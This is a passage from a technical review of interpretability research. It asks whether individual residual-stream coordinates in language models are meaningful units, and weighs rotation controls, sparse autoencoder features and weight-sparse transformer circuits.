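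Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter measure. They used images in which people had labeled every pixel with concepts such as "lamp" or "grass". For each unit, they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the regions of each concept. The score was the area shared by both regions divided by the area covered by either, and a unit counted as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and repeated the measurement. The number of different concepts with a detector fell gradually as the rotation increased, and was 80% lower at the full rotation. The rotation removes no information, because undoing it restores the original output. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations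 via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the test on a second network and found the same result.

The two measures test different properties of a unit. For almost any direction, the ten images with the highest projections will resemble each other, because a network gives similar images similar activations. Distinguishing lamps from everything else across a whole dataset is much harder, and few random directions can do it.

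This result does not carry over to the residual stream. AlexNet's units pass through ReLU, so the architecture fixes their axes, as it does for MLP neurons. Residual coordinates are closer to word vectors, which Szegedy and colleagues describe as stable only up to a rotation. For the same reason, Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for units on axes that the network treats differently from other directions. BERT's architecture favors the coordinate axes, but in other models little besides the optimizer singles them out, so residual coordinates there could be much less meaningful than AlexNet's units.

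Some recent work avoids the problem. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) looks for part-of-speech neurons in Llama-3-8B's feed-forward layers, where the nonlinearity singles out individual coordinates. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probes residual vectors for a word's identity and inflection, which requires no claim about single coordinates.

### Random directions in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran a version of the control on a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took BERT's final-layer vector for the special start token, which often serves as a summary of a sentence, and found the sentences with the highest values in a given coordinate. For coordinate 221, the top sentences in a set of Quora questions were about the meanings of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences were about historical events and began with a date, and the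 top sentences from novels described people taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then showed annotators groups of ten sentences without telling them whether a group was random. Two annotators judged each group:

| Source of the ten sentences | Groups | Both found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
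| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" found that random directions looked as meaningful as coordinates. It attributes this to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences that score highest along any direction tend to come from the same neighborhood. Each of the four datasets also occupies its own region, so the neighborhood changes with the dataset. On average, a coordinate showed 2.5 different patterns across the datasets.

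The experiment is strong evidence against labeling a coordinate from its top sentences in one dataset, but much weaker evidence that BERT's coordinates are arbitrary. With so few groups, it could miss a real difference of 15 points, and almost any direction passes its measure, as with the one Szegedy and colleagues used. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found more stable relationships. They divided the sentences into five groups by a coordinate's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This held in all four datasets for 1.9% of the pairs of coordinates and words, far more than chance would give. They did not report the same count for random directions, which would have been a better test.

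### A full rotation test on twelve models

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran what appears to be the first direct test of residual coordinates against rotated axes. They tested 12 models from six families, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Pythia but not BERT. They compared each model's coordinates with the coordinates of other models, brain scans of people reading the same sentences, and linguistic labels such as whether a sentence is grammatical. For each of these targets, they picked the coordinate with the strongest correlation on one part of the data and measured its correlation on the rest. Then they rotated the model's vectors at random and repeated the procedure.

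| Target | Correlation, original axes | Correlation, random axes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of other models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain scans, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain scans, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The original axes matched better than rotated axes in all 12 model pairs, and for all 12 models in both brain experiments. Matches to the linguistic targets, which covered word forms, syntax and word meaning, also declined under rotation. De Varda and colleagues then searched for the rotation that gives the best match, and it matched much better than the original axes did. They call the original axes "partially canonical".

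This is the best evidence so far that coordinates track properties better than random directions do, but the advantage is small, and outlier coordinates could explain much of it. As in the earlier example, an outlier that varies ten times as much as the other 767 coordinates adds about 0.36 units of variation to every randomly rotated axis. This raises each axis's variance from 1 to about 1.13 and lowers its correlation with anything unrelated to the outlier by about 6%, which alone would reduce 0.27 to about 0.25. The rotated axes would do worse because the outlier contaminates all of them, not because the ordinary coordinates are meaningful. Scaling all coordinates to the same variance before rotating them, or leaving out the outliers, would remove this effect.

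### Do coordinates match across seeds?

McCann compared Pythia-70m models and found no sign that coordinates match across seeds. De Varda and colleagues also compared two copies of Pythia-160M with different seeds. The best-matching coordinates of the two copies had an average correlation of 0.30, slightly higher than for pairs of different models. Rotation lowered it by about as much as for other pairs, so most of the correlation remains on random axes, which fits McCann's result.

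Earlier studies reported matches without this baseline. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) measures how strongly each coordinate in one model correlates with its best match in another. According to Durrani and colleagues, it found that the models have similar representations but different individual neurons.

MLP neurons, whose axes are not arbitrary, are a useful comparison. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared neurons across five GPT-2 models with different seeds and subtracted the best correlation that randomly rotated neurons achieve. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in GPT-2 medium exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) warns that the rotated baseline may grow with model size, so the smaller share in GPT-2 medium need not mean that its neurons are less alike.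 If so few MLP neurons recur, weak matches between residual coordinates are not surprising.

The random starting weights also influence which coordinate stands out. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that an untrained transformer already tends to have its largest value in certain coordinates of the final layer, whatever the input. After training, this tendency resembled that of the model's own starting weights more than that of a different seed.

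### Claims with and without the control

Without a rotation control, a study of grammar neurons can show that the hidden state contains a property and that a particular set of coordinates predicts it with a certain accuracy. It cannot show that the model stores the property in those coordinates, or that one property or model is more localized than another. The selected coordinates don't have to be special to be useful. Durrani and colleagues suggest using them as a smaller and faster input for other classifiers, and Antverg and Belinkov used them to change the tense or gender of a predicted word.

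As a control, the researcher rotates the saved vectors, ranks the new axes from scratch, retrains the probe on the best k, and repeats this for several rotations. If the original coordinates do clearly better, the study can claim that they track the property better than random directions do, and the difference in accuracy measures how much better. A claim that the model uses these coordinates needs a further comparison, in which the researcher changes the model's vectors by the same amount along the top coordinates and along the top axes of a rotated version. The probing control adds little computation, since it needs no new model training and only one matrix multiplication per rotation before the usual analysis.

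## Residual coordinates against sparse autoencoder features

A random rotation can show that coordinates are no better than arbitrary directions, but finding better directions usually requires another tool, most often a sparse autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison available by scoring learned features, residual coordinates and random directions on the same scale.

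### How a sparse autoencoder learns its directions

For a residual vector x, the autoencoder of Cunningham and colleagues computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc.

M has one row per feature, each of length 1. The entry cᵢ is the strength of feature i, and x̂ is the sum of the rows weighted by their strengths. Training adjusts M and b to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ cᵢ.

The first term is the copy's error. The second grows with the total strength of the active features, so the autoencoder does best when a few well-chosen directions account for each vector. The row length is fixed because the autoencoder could otherwise make the second term tiny by lengthening the rows and shrinking c. Cunningham and colleagues worked mostly with Pythia-70M, which has 512 residual coordinates, and Pythia-410M, which has 1,024. They trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million vectors. In the main comparison, the autoencoders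 had twice as many features as the stream has coordinates.

The autoencoder penalizes the strengths c, whereas the L1 probes used to find grammar neurons penalize the entries of a weight vector. Rotating the activations and the rows of M together changes neither the strengths nor the size of the error. The objective therefore neither favors nor disfavors features that lie on a coordinate axis.

### Scoring an explanation

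To compare thousands of units, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated method that OpenAI researchers had introduced:

1. Run the model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens, and record the unit's value at each token as a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest values, and ask it what the unit responds to.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5, and have it guess the unit's values on five other high-scoring fragments and five random ones.
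4. Take the correlation between the guesses and the real values as the score.

A feature for words beginning with W scored 0.55, and one for legal terms scored 0.19. A third, which GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so the description was useless.

The paper scored 150 learned features, 150 coordinates and 150 random directions, as well as principal components and independent components (the directions along which the activations look least Gaussian). Learned features scored far higher than everything else in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. Independent components, the best of the alternatives overall, had caught up by layer 4, and the learned features were barely ahead in layer 5, the last layer. The paper gives these average scores in plots, not in a table.

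Cunningham and colleagues found the coordinates no more interpretable than random directions. Since outliers are rare, a sample of 150 coordinates consists almost entirely of ordinary ones. The result is therefore useful evidence about ordinary coordinates, which the kurtosis studies left unresolved, but it can't rule out a small advantage over random directions. The five feature scores that Cunningham and colleagues list individually have a standard deviation of about 0.28. If coordinate scores vary as much, the difference between two averages of 150 has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the comparison could easily miss an effect as small as the one de Varda and colleagues measured.

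For example, one learned feature in Pythia-70M responded almost only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token. Among single coordinates, coordinate 21 represented apostrophes best, but they made up much of only its highest activation range and little of its middle and lower ranges. It was also only the tenth-largest entry in the feature's direction, and none of the nine coordinates with larger entries had apostrophes among their top activations.

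Two other well-known comparisons do not test residual coordinates. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, found random autoencoder features more interpretable than random MLP neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) also favors learned features over principal components, independent components and random directions, but it uses MLP activations.

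### High scores without learned features

Automated interpretability scores can be high even for features from a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well as features from trained models. A high score can therefore reflect patterns in the text that any network passes along.

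Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead. They worked mainly on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B at layer 12, with 73,728 features, and tested three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions that rebuild x stay at their random starting values.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each of these directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
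- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when a feature is active stay random, and only the activation threshold and the decoder are learned.

| Measure | Restricted autoencoders | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The interpretability scores here are not comparable with the correlations above. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the newer version of the method, in which a language model predicts whether a feature is active in each text and the score is the share of correct predictions. Guessing by coin flip would give 0.5 on average.

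The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given target has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, but turning that direction 37 degrees toward the target can raise the cosine to 0.67. The frozen encoder is more troubling because a random direction determines where each feature is active.

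The result of Cunningham and colleagues may partly reflect a difference in sparsity. Their learned features are zero at most tokens, while the coordinates and random directions they used for comparison are positive at about half of them. Keeping only a direction's top values might make it look more interpretable, much as the top sentences for almost any direction in BERT look coherent. When they limited how many principal or independent components could be active at once, the gap narrowed only slightly, but they did not report the same check for coordinates. The difference in sparsity does not affect their finding that coordinates are about as interpretable as random directions, since both were treated the same way.

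Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions appeared much more often than others, three of four autoencoder types recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, although these autoencoders explained 71% of the variance. The fourth type recovered 43%. An autoencoder can thus reconstruct its input fairly well without recovering most of the directions that produced it.

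### Using the units to change behavior

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compare autoencoder features with the neurons of a "Base" model. They define a neuron as one entry of a layer's hidden state and intervene after the last transformer block has added its output to the residual stream, so the Base neurons are residual coordinates.

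For each unit, they estimate how its values are distributed within each of k concepts, such as four parts of speech. They then compute

score = √(J / log₂ k),

where J is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the separate distributions. J is the number of bits that one value of the unit gives about which concept is present, if all k are equally likely. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The averages for Gemma-2-2B were:

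| Units | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia topics | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual coordinates | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| About 16,000 features | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| About 65,000 features | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

On parts of speech, a unit with a score of 0.343 gives 0.24 bits of the 2 needed to identify the concept, and one with a score of 0.600 gives 0.72 bits. But the definition of the score favors sparse units. Fereidouni and colleagues assign a score of 1 to any unit that is active for only one concept, which a coordinate can never be because it has a nonzero value at practically every token. They also did not score random directions, so the first row does not show whether coordinates separate concepts any better than other directions would.

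The next experiment tested whether the models could lose one concept while keeping the others. The method shrinks a unit's value in proportion to the probability that the target concept produced it. Selectivity was the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. For named entities in Gemma, selectivity was 0.079 with coordinates and 0.507 with the larger autoencoder. In an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it was 0.089 with coordinates and 0.567 with features, but perplexity rose by only 0.04 with coordinates and by 3.39 with features. In that model, the features allowed a more selective change but did much more damage to general ability.

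*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, gives less favorable results for autoencoders. One part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a variable, such as which answer option is correct. Researchers run the model on a changed question, copy selected parts of its hidden vector into the original run, and check whether the answer changes as it should if those parts carry the variable. Autoencoder features did no better than the standard dimensions of the hidden vector. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses examples of the variable to learn the directions that carry it.

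The tie between coordinates and autoencoder features does not show that coordinates are meaningful units. A large enough selection of coordinates can capture a variable even on arbitrary axes, as with the grammar neurons, so only a rotation control could show whether these particular axes matter. The supervised method's success suggests that the variables do have directions, but that neither the coordinates nor the autoencoders isolate them well.

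Unsupervised methods may still come to match supervised ones. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by their local geometry instead of using one set of directions everywhere. On two of the benchmark's task families, its method consistently improved on the unsupervised baselines. It beat distributed alignment search, a supervised method, at isolating which continent a place belongs to, and on Llama-3.1-8B it came within two points of it on the other tasks.

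### Features that do not reproduce

If autoencoder features are the model's real units, different autoencoders trained on the same layer should find the same ones. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared only if its two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and its two decoder directions did too. The table gives the proportion of features that were shared.

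| Autoencoder type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in a batch | 2% | 17% | 29% |

At 25 and 50 million vectors, the autoencoders copied their input almost as well as the reference, but more than half of their features had no close counterpart in the reference. In one pair of moderately similar features, the automatic description of one was medical topics, while the other's was mathematical expressions and code.

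Even these percentages may be too high. Two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs have the same index in both autoencoders (2782 and 1507), which is very unlikely to happen by chance among at least 16,000 features. The two runs probably started from the same random directions, and some features stayed close to them. Korznikov and colleagues suspected that autoencoder features in general stay close to their starting directions, which is why they tried the soft-frozen version. Ghosh and colleagues also cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders with different random starts learn substantially different features from the same data, and another study, which found that the unstable features contribute little to the copy and fall within small subspaces that do recur across runs. Different autoencoders may therefore learn the same subspaces but different directions within them.

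Sparse autoencoder features can differ between training runs on the same model, whereas coordinate 317 is the same for everyone who uses that model. This only weakly favors coordinates, since a random direction saved to a file is just as reproducible.

### Do learned features line up with coordinates?

Some learned features line up with outlier coordinates. When Cunningham and colleagues looked for features active at an apostrophe in a test sentence, the strongest one read mainly from an outlier coordinate. This fits the early evidence from the LessWrong comparison of Adam and SGD. Neither group counted how many features are aligned. A simple way to measure alignment would be to compute the share of each feature's squared length that lies on its largest coordinate. For a random direction in 512 dimensions this share is about 2%, so a feature with half its squared length on one coordinate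 would stand out.

A sparse autoencoder feature could align with an outlier coordinate because of the model's activations. The training objective squares the reconstruction error, so missing a variation of 20 in one coordinate adds as much to the loss as missing a variation of 1 in each of 400 ordinary coordinates. A feature along the outlier therefore reduces the loss a lot, whichever optimizer trains the autoencoder.

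The autoencoder's training could also align its features with the residual coordinates. Cunningham and colleagues trained M with Adam, which favors the coordinate axes even though the objective does not. An autoencoder could therefore find features on these axes even if the residual stream had no preferred axes.

The way to tell these apart is to rotate the activations before training:

1. Draw a random rotation R and replace every activation x by Rx.
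2. Train the autoencoder on the rotated activations with the same settings.
3. Turn each learned direction f back into the original axes as Rᵀf.

If the alignment comes from the model, the directions should line up with the original coordinates after step 3. If it comes from the autoencoder's Adam optimizer, they should line up with the rotated axes before step 3 and look random afterwards. Another check is to train an autoencoder with Adam on the activations of a language model trained with SGD, where any alignment would have to come from the autoencoder.

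The autoencoder in the rotated run may train worse and learn different features for that reason. On the original axes, an outlier produces large gradients in its own column of M, so Adam scales down that column's steps. After rotation, the outlier contributes to every column, and Adam can no longer adjust for it separately. Rescaling the outliers before rotating would reduce the problem.

Adam probably explains little of the alignment. In the experiment by Elhage and colleagues, the axes mattered much less when each layer had its own random rotation, and an autoencoder is a single small network with no other layers to reinforce a bias toward particular axes. This is an argument by analogy, but the rotated run would take little compute, since Cunningham and colleagues trained an autoencoder in under an hour on one graphics card.

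### Directions singled out by what they do

A direction can also be special because of its role in the computation. A transformer's final matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the normalized stream vector. Rotating the whole model leaves the scores unchanged, so the row for "Paris" still gives the score for "Paris", whereas a coordinate does not keep its meaning. The row has this role whichever optimizer trained the model.

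Guda's 2026 single-author preprint uses the row of the token that the model is about to predict as a reference direction. It removes this direction from the residual vectors and ranks the remaining directions by their variance across prompts. The directions with the most variance form group D, the next ones form group S, and the rest, more than 99% of the dimensions in nearly every model, form group F.

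On a set of 224 short questions, D had an effective dimension of about 4 in ten instruction-tuned models. The dimension did not grow with the width of the stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. With more varied prompts, it was about 14. The dimension was therefore low partly because the short questions asked for few different things, as Guda recognizes.

Guda also emphasizes that the prediction direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation. But almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions, and the prediction direction is somewhat closer to the main axes than a random direction would be. Its angles correspond to cosines of 0.05 to 0.10, while a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with a given axis.

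The evidence for a functional role comes from interventions. At about 70% of the model's depth, Guda scrambled one group of directions by applying a fixed random rotation within it at every step of text generation. The rotation changes the direction of that part of the vector but not its length. Scrambling D changed the output after 1.2 tokens on average and the type of response in 42% of cases, for example from continuing a story to doing something else. Scrambling S changed the type of response in 9% of cases. Scrambling a random 12-dimensional subspace did so in 1.5%, and the output first changed after about 23 tokens.

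The random subspace is a weak control because it holds very little of the vector. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, 12 random directions contain about 0.3% of the squared length, whereas D contains the directions of greatest variation by construction. Scrambling D therefore changes the vector far more and should affect the output sooner. The highest-variance part of F also changed the output about as quickly as S did, although Guda's ordering places that part further from the prediction. Showing that closeness to the prediction matters would require comparing changes of equal size, including changes to high-variance directions chosen without reference to the predicted token.

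## Weight-sparse transformers, where few weights touch each coordinate

Researchers at OpenAI built models whose training directly rewards giving a feature its own coordinate, unlike the training of the models discussed so far. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while holding nearly all of the weights at zero. They wanted each behavior to be carried out by a small circuit, meaning a few parts of the network joined by a few weights. These parts include single residual coordinates, which the paper calls channels.

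### Holding weights at zero

Each training step begins with an ordinary AdamW update. The training code then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all of them at first, then lowers the number over the first half of training until only about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero in the sparsest models. Most of the models have 8 layers and 2,048 residual coordinates.

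Weight sparsity ties a model to its coordinate axes. An MLP neuron might read the residual stream through 4 non-zero weights. After a random rotation R of the stream, the neuron's row of weights is a mixture of 4 columns of R, and practically all of its 2,048 entries are non-zero. The rotated row computes the same thing with about 500 times as many weights, and keeping only its 4 largest entries would discard about 98% of its squared length. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs keeps the zeros, so a coordinate's index still depends on the random seed.

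The architecture also favors the axes. Wherever a layer reads from the stream or writes to it, an operation called AbsTopK keeps the quarter of the values with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero. Like ReLU, it does not commute with rotation. With two coordinates and one value kept, (3, 1) becomes (3, 0), but if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, apply the operation and rotate back, we get (2, 2). A finished weight-sparse model therefore lacks the rotation symmetry that a finished Adam-trained model normally has. Gao and colleagues found that adding this mild activation sparsity to weight sparsity helped but that too much of it hurt, so the results below are not due to the weight limit alone.

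### What a limit on weights rewards

Suppose one unit writes a feature to the stream and three later units read it. If the feature lies on one coordinate, the model needs one weight to write it and three to read it. If the feature is spread over k coordinates, the model needs 4k weights, or 8,192 if it is spread over all 2,048 coordinates of the stream. Each matrix has a fixed number of non-zero weights, so every extra weight used for this feature leaves one fewer for other features.

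Adam can make a few coordinates very large, but neither its per-weight scaling nor weight decay penalizes spreading a feature over many coordinates. If anything, Adam's first step spreads the change more evenly over the weights than the gradient does. Weight decay shrinks all weights by the same factor, whether they are (1, 0) or (0.71, 0.71).

Gao and colleagues also use AdamW, so Adam's bias could contribute to their results. But they set ε to 0.1, ten million times the usual 10⁻⁸, and a large ε weakens that bias. They also found that the kurtosis of the residual activations rose as they made the weights sparser, which suggests that the weight limit is the main cause of their results.

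In a weight-sparse transformer, a coordinate is a unit because few weights read from it or write to it. In an ordinary model, every layer reads and writes every coordinate, so the whole network feeds or depends on any one of them, and the same is true of any rotated axis. In a weight-sparse model, a coordinate's value is a sum of a few contributions, and it can affect the output only through a few weights. If an MLP neuron writes to the coordinate, the coordinate also inherits some of that neuron's behavior, and the neuron's axis is not arbitrary. An informal post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, makes the assumption explicit by stating that sparse weights imply sparse connections between features if we take the neurons and residual coordinates to be the features.

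Limiting how many weights touch each coordinate doesn't force it to carry only one feature. Gao and colleagues report that concepts are often still spread across several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models, and they suspect that wider models might help. When they widened the residual stream and kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, the loss fell and the circuits got smaller.

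### A circuit that counts brackets

A circuit in the paper consists of nodes joined by edges, which are non-zero weights. A node is an MLP neuron, a value that a layer reads from or writes to one residual coordinate, or an entry of an attention head's query, key or value vector. Single coordinates are therefore among the nodes, and a coordinate that several layers use appears as several nodes.

To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues took a task with two possible answers and trained an on-off switch for every node. Switching a node off fixed it at its average value over ordinary training text. They looked for the smallest set of nodes that reached a loss of 0.15 on the task.

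One of the 20 tasks is to close a Python list with "]" if it is flat and "]]" if it is nested. The circuit works as follows:

1. The embedding of the open-bracket token writes to coordinates 759, 826 and 1711, which therefore mark open brackets.
2. In layer 2, an attention head adds these three coordinates together into one value. Its attention is spread evenly over the text so far, so it writes the average of the bracket marker to coordinate 1249. The size of this coordinate represents the nesting depth.
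3. In layer 4, a second head reads coordinate 1249 as part of its query. The softmax acts as a threshold, because only in nested lists is the query strong enough to draw attention away from an attention sink. The head then writes a positive value to coordinate 1079, which means "close a nested list".
4. Coordinate 1079 raises the score of "]]", partly through the last MLP layer.

Gao and colleagues simplified this circuit by hand and used ablations to check that the simplification didn't hide anything. For example, layer 3 also writes to coordinate 1249. Setting that write to zero raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.004 nats per token, while replacing it with a linear function of layer 2's write raised the loss by only 0.0007. Layer 3 therefore seems mostly to amplify the depth signal, not to store something else in the same coordinate. In a similar check on the last MLP layer, zeroing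 the output raised the loss by 0.00027 nats and a linear replacement raised it by 0.00006.

The most convincing test of the circuit is whether it predicts the model's errors. A 10-token nested list with two open brackets has an average of 0.2, and a flat list of the same length with one has an average of 0.1. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens without new open brackets, its average also falls to 0.1, so the circuit should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, and its errors followed the size of coordinate 1249. An unmatched open bracket in a comment caused the opposite error, making the model close a flat list with "]]". Longer lists also misled dense models of similar ability. These models may count brackets in a similar way, but their errors don't show whether they keep the count in one coordinate.

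A simpler circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes strings with the right type of quotation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes its five residual coordinates. One carries single quotes and another double quotes. An MLP layer turns these into a coordinate that marks any quote and one that distinguishes the two types. An attention head in layer 10 then finds the opening quote and copies its type to the final token. Gao and colleagues examined what this head writes to coordinate 83 across the whole training distribution. The value was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this example because it was clean, and note that other nodes are less so.

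### Circuit size and cost

At the same pretraining loss, the weight-sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Gao and colleagues mainly measure size by the number of edges, which somewhat favors sparse models because almost every pair of nodes in a dense model is connected. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks, with a weaker and less consistent difference on the third. The 16-fold difference also doesn't show that the dense model's computation is 16 times more complicated. If the dense model's features lie along directions other than its coordinates, a circuit built from those coordinates would be large even if the computation were simple.

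Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and inference as dense models of similar ability. GPUs are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights prevent this. Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of parameters fixed also raises its loss. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce frontier models, and suggest building interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3 instead.

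### A coordinate's role can change when the model is pruned

Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and found that a circuit can perform a task well without showing what the full model does. One circuit's task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Layer 1's attention wrote a value to coordinate 244 that indicated the first name's gender and lowered the score of "him". In the full model, that value at the last token did not depend on the first name. In another circuit, the value an MLP layer wrote to coordinate 1455 identified questions, but in the full model it did not.

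Pruning also produced a circuit for a nonsense task. Drori changed a pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes exceeded 95% accuracy on this task, while about 10 nodes were enough for a similar loss on the original task.

Normalization is part of the cause, as it is when outlier coordinates are removed. Pruning shortens the residual vector, so normalization turns a small push toward the right answer into a large one. When Drori fixed the normalization at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger, though not always more faithful.

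These results seriously weaken any claim about a coordinate that rests only on its behavior in a pruned circuit. They weaken the claims about coordinate 1249 less, because the predicted errors occurred in the full model. Drori replaced pruned nodes with zero rather than their averages, and acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits. He attributes the problem to the pruning method and takes no position on weight-sparse training. A commenter on the post suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to switch off to do the most damage.

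### Single weights that have a description

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one MLP weight to zero in the full, unpruned model and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short program that describes those places, such as "the token is import or from". To test the description, they set the weight to zero everywhere except where the program applies, and then only where it applies. If the description is good, the first test restores most of the performance lost by zeroing the weight everywhere, and the second restores little of it.

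The table shows the share of non-zero weights that passed on the text used to write the description, and the share that passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

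The two story models are the best comparison because they share an architecture, but only one was trained to have sparse weights. In the dense model, almost no single weight has a stable description, which suggests that ordinary training does not turn coordinates into meaningful units.

In the Python model, one MLP neuron responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights, each from a different residual coordinate. The weights' descriptions distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among others. The method finds when a weight matters but not what it computes. Its programs mostly use one to three neighboring tokens, so it would miss a weight whose importance depends on the meaning of a passage.

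### How many of the four claims hold

The first claim holds for weight-sparse models, since their activations become more heavy-tailed as the weights become sparser. The second holds for coordinates such as 83 and 1249, and Gao and colleagues found randomly chosen coordinates "somewhat interpretable". The evidence for the fourth claim is better than in any earlier case, because researchers can trace which weights read a coordinate and predict the model's mistakes from its value.

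The third claim lacks a direct test. Gao and colleagues compare sparse models with dense ones, but they do not compare coordinates with random directions in the same model. A random direction would get only about 2% of its length from coordinate 1249 and the rest from coordinates with other functions, so it should track nesting depth much less well. The difference would be smaller if many other coordinates also encoded the depth. The rotation test of de Varda and colleagues would measure this difference, and the same rotations could provide the missing control for the fourth claim.

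### Carrying the results over to ordinary models

Limiting the weights seems essential for making coordinates interpretable, but not for making other units interpretable. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active at a time. On an automated test, descriptions of these neurons predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss. But each neuron can write to every coordinate of the residual stream, so this design gives the coordinates no comparable reason to become meaningful.

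*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that sparse connections can also be added after training, by approximating a trained weight matrix W as a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few. The method worked on models up to Qwen3.5-27B, and its circuits had fewer edges than those from learned replacement networks at the same accuracy. The new units are not residual coordinates, but the method depends on the residual axes. If those axes were arbitrary, it should work equally well on randomly rotated weights, so comparing its results on the original and rotated weights would be an easy test of whether an ordinary model's coordinates matter.

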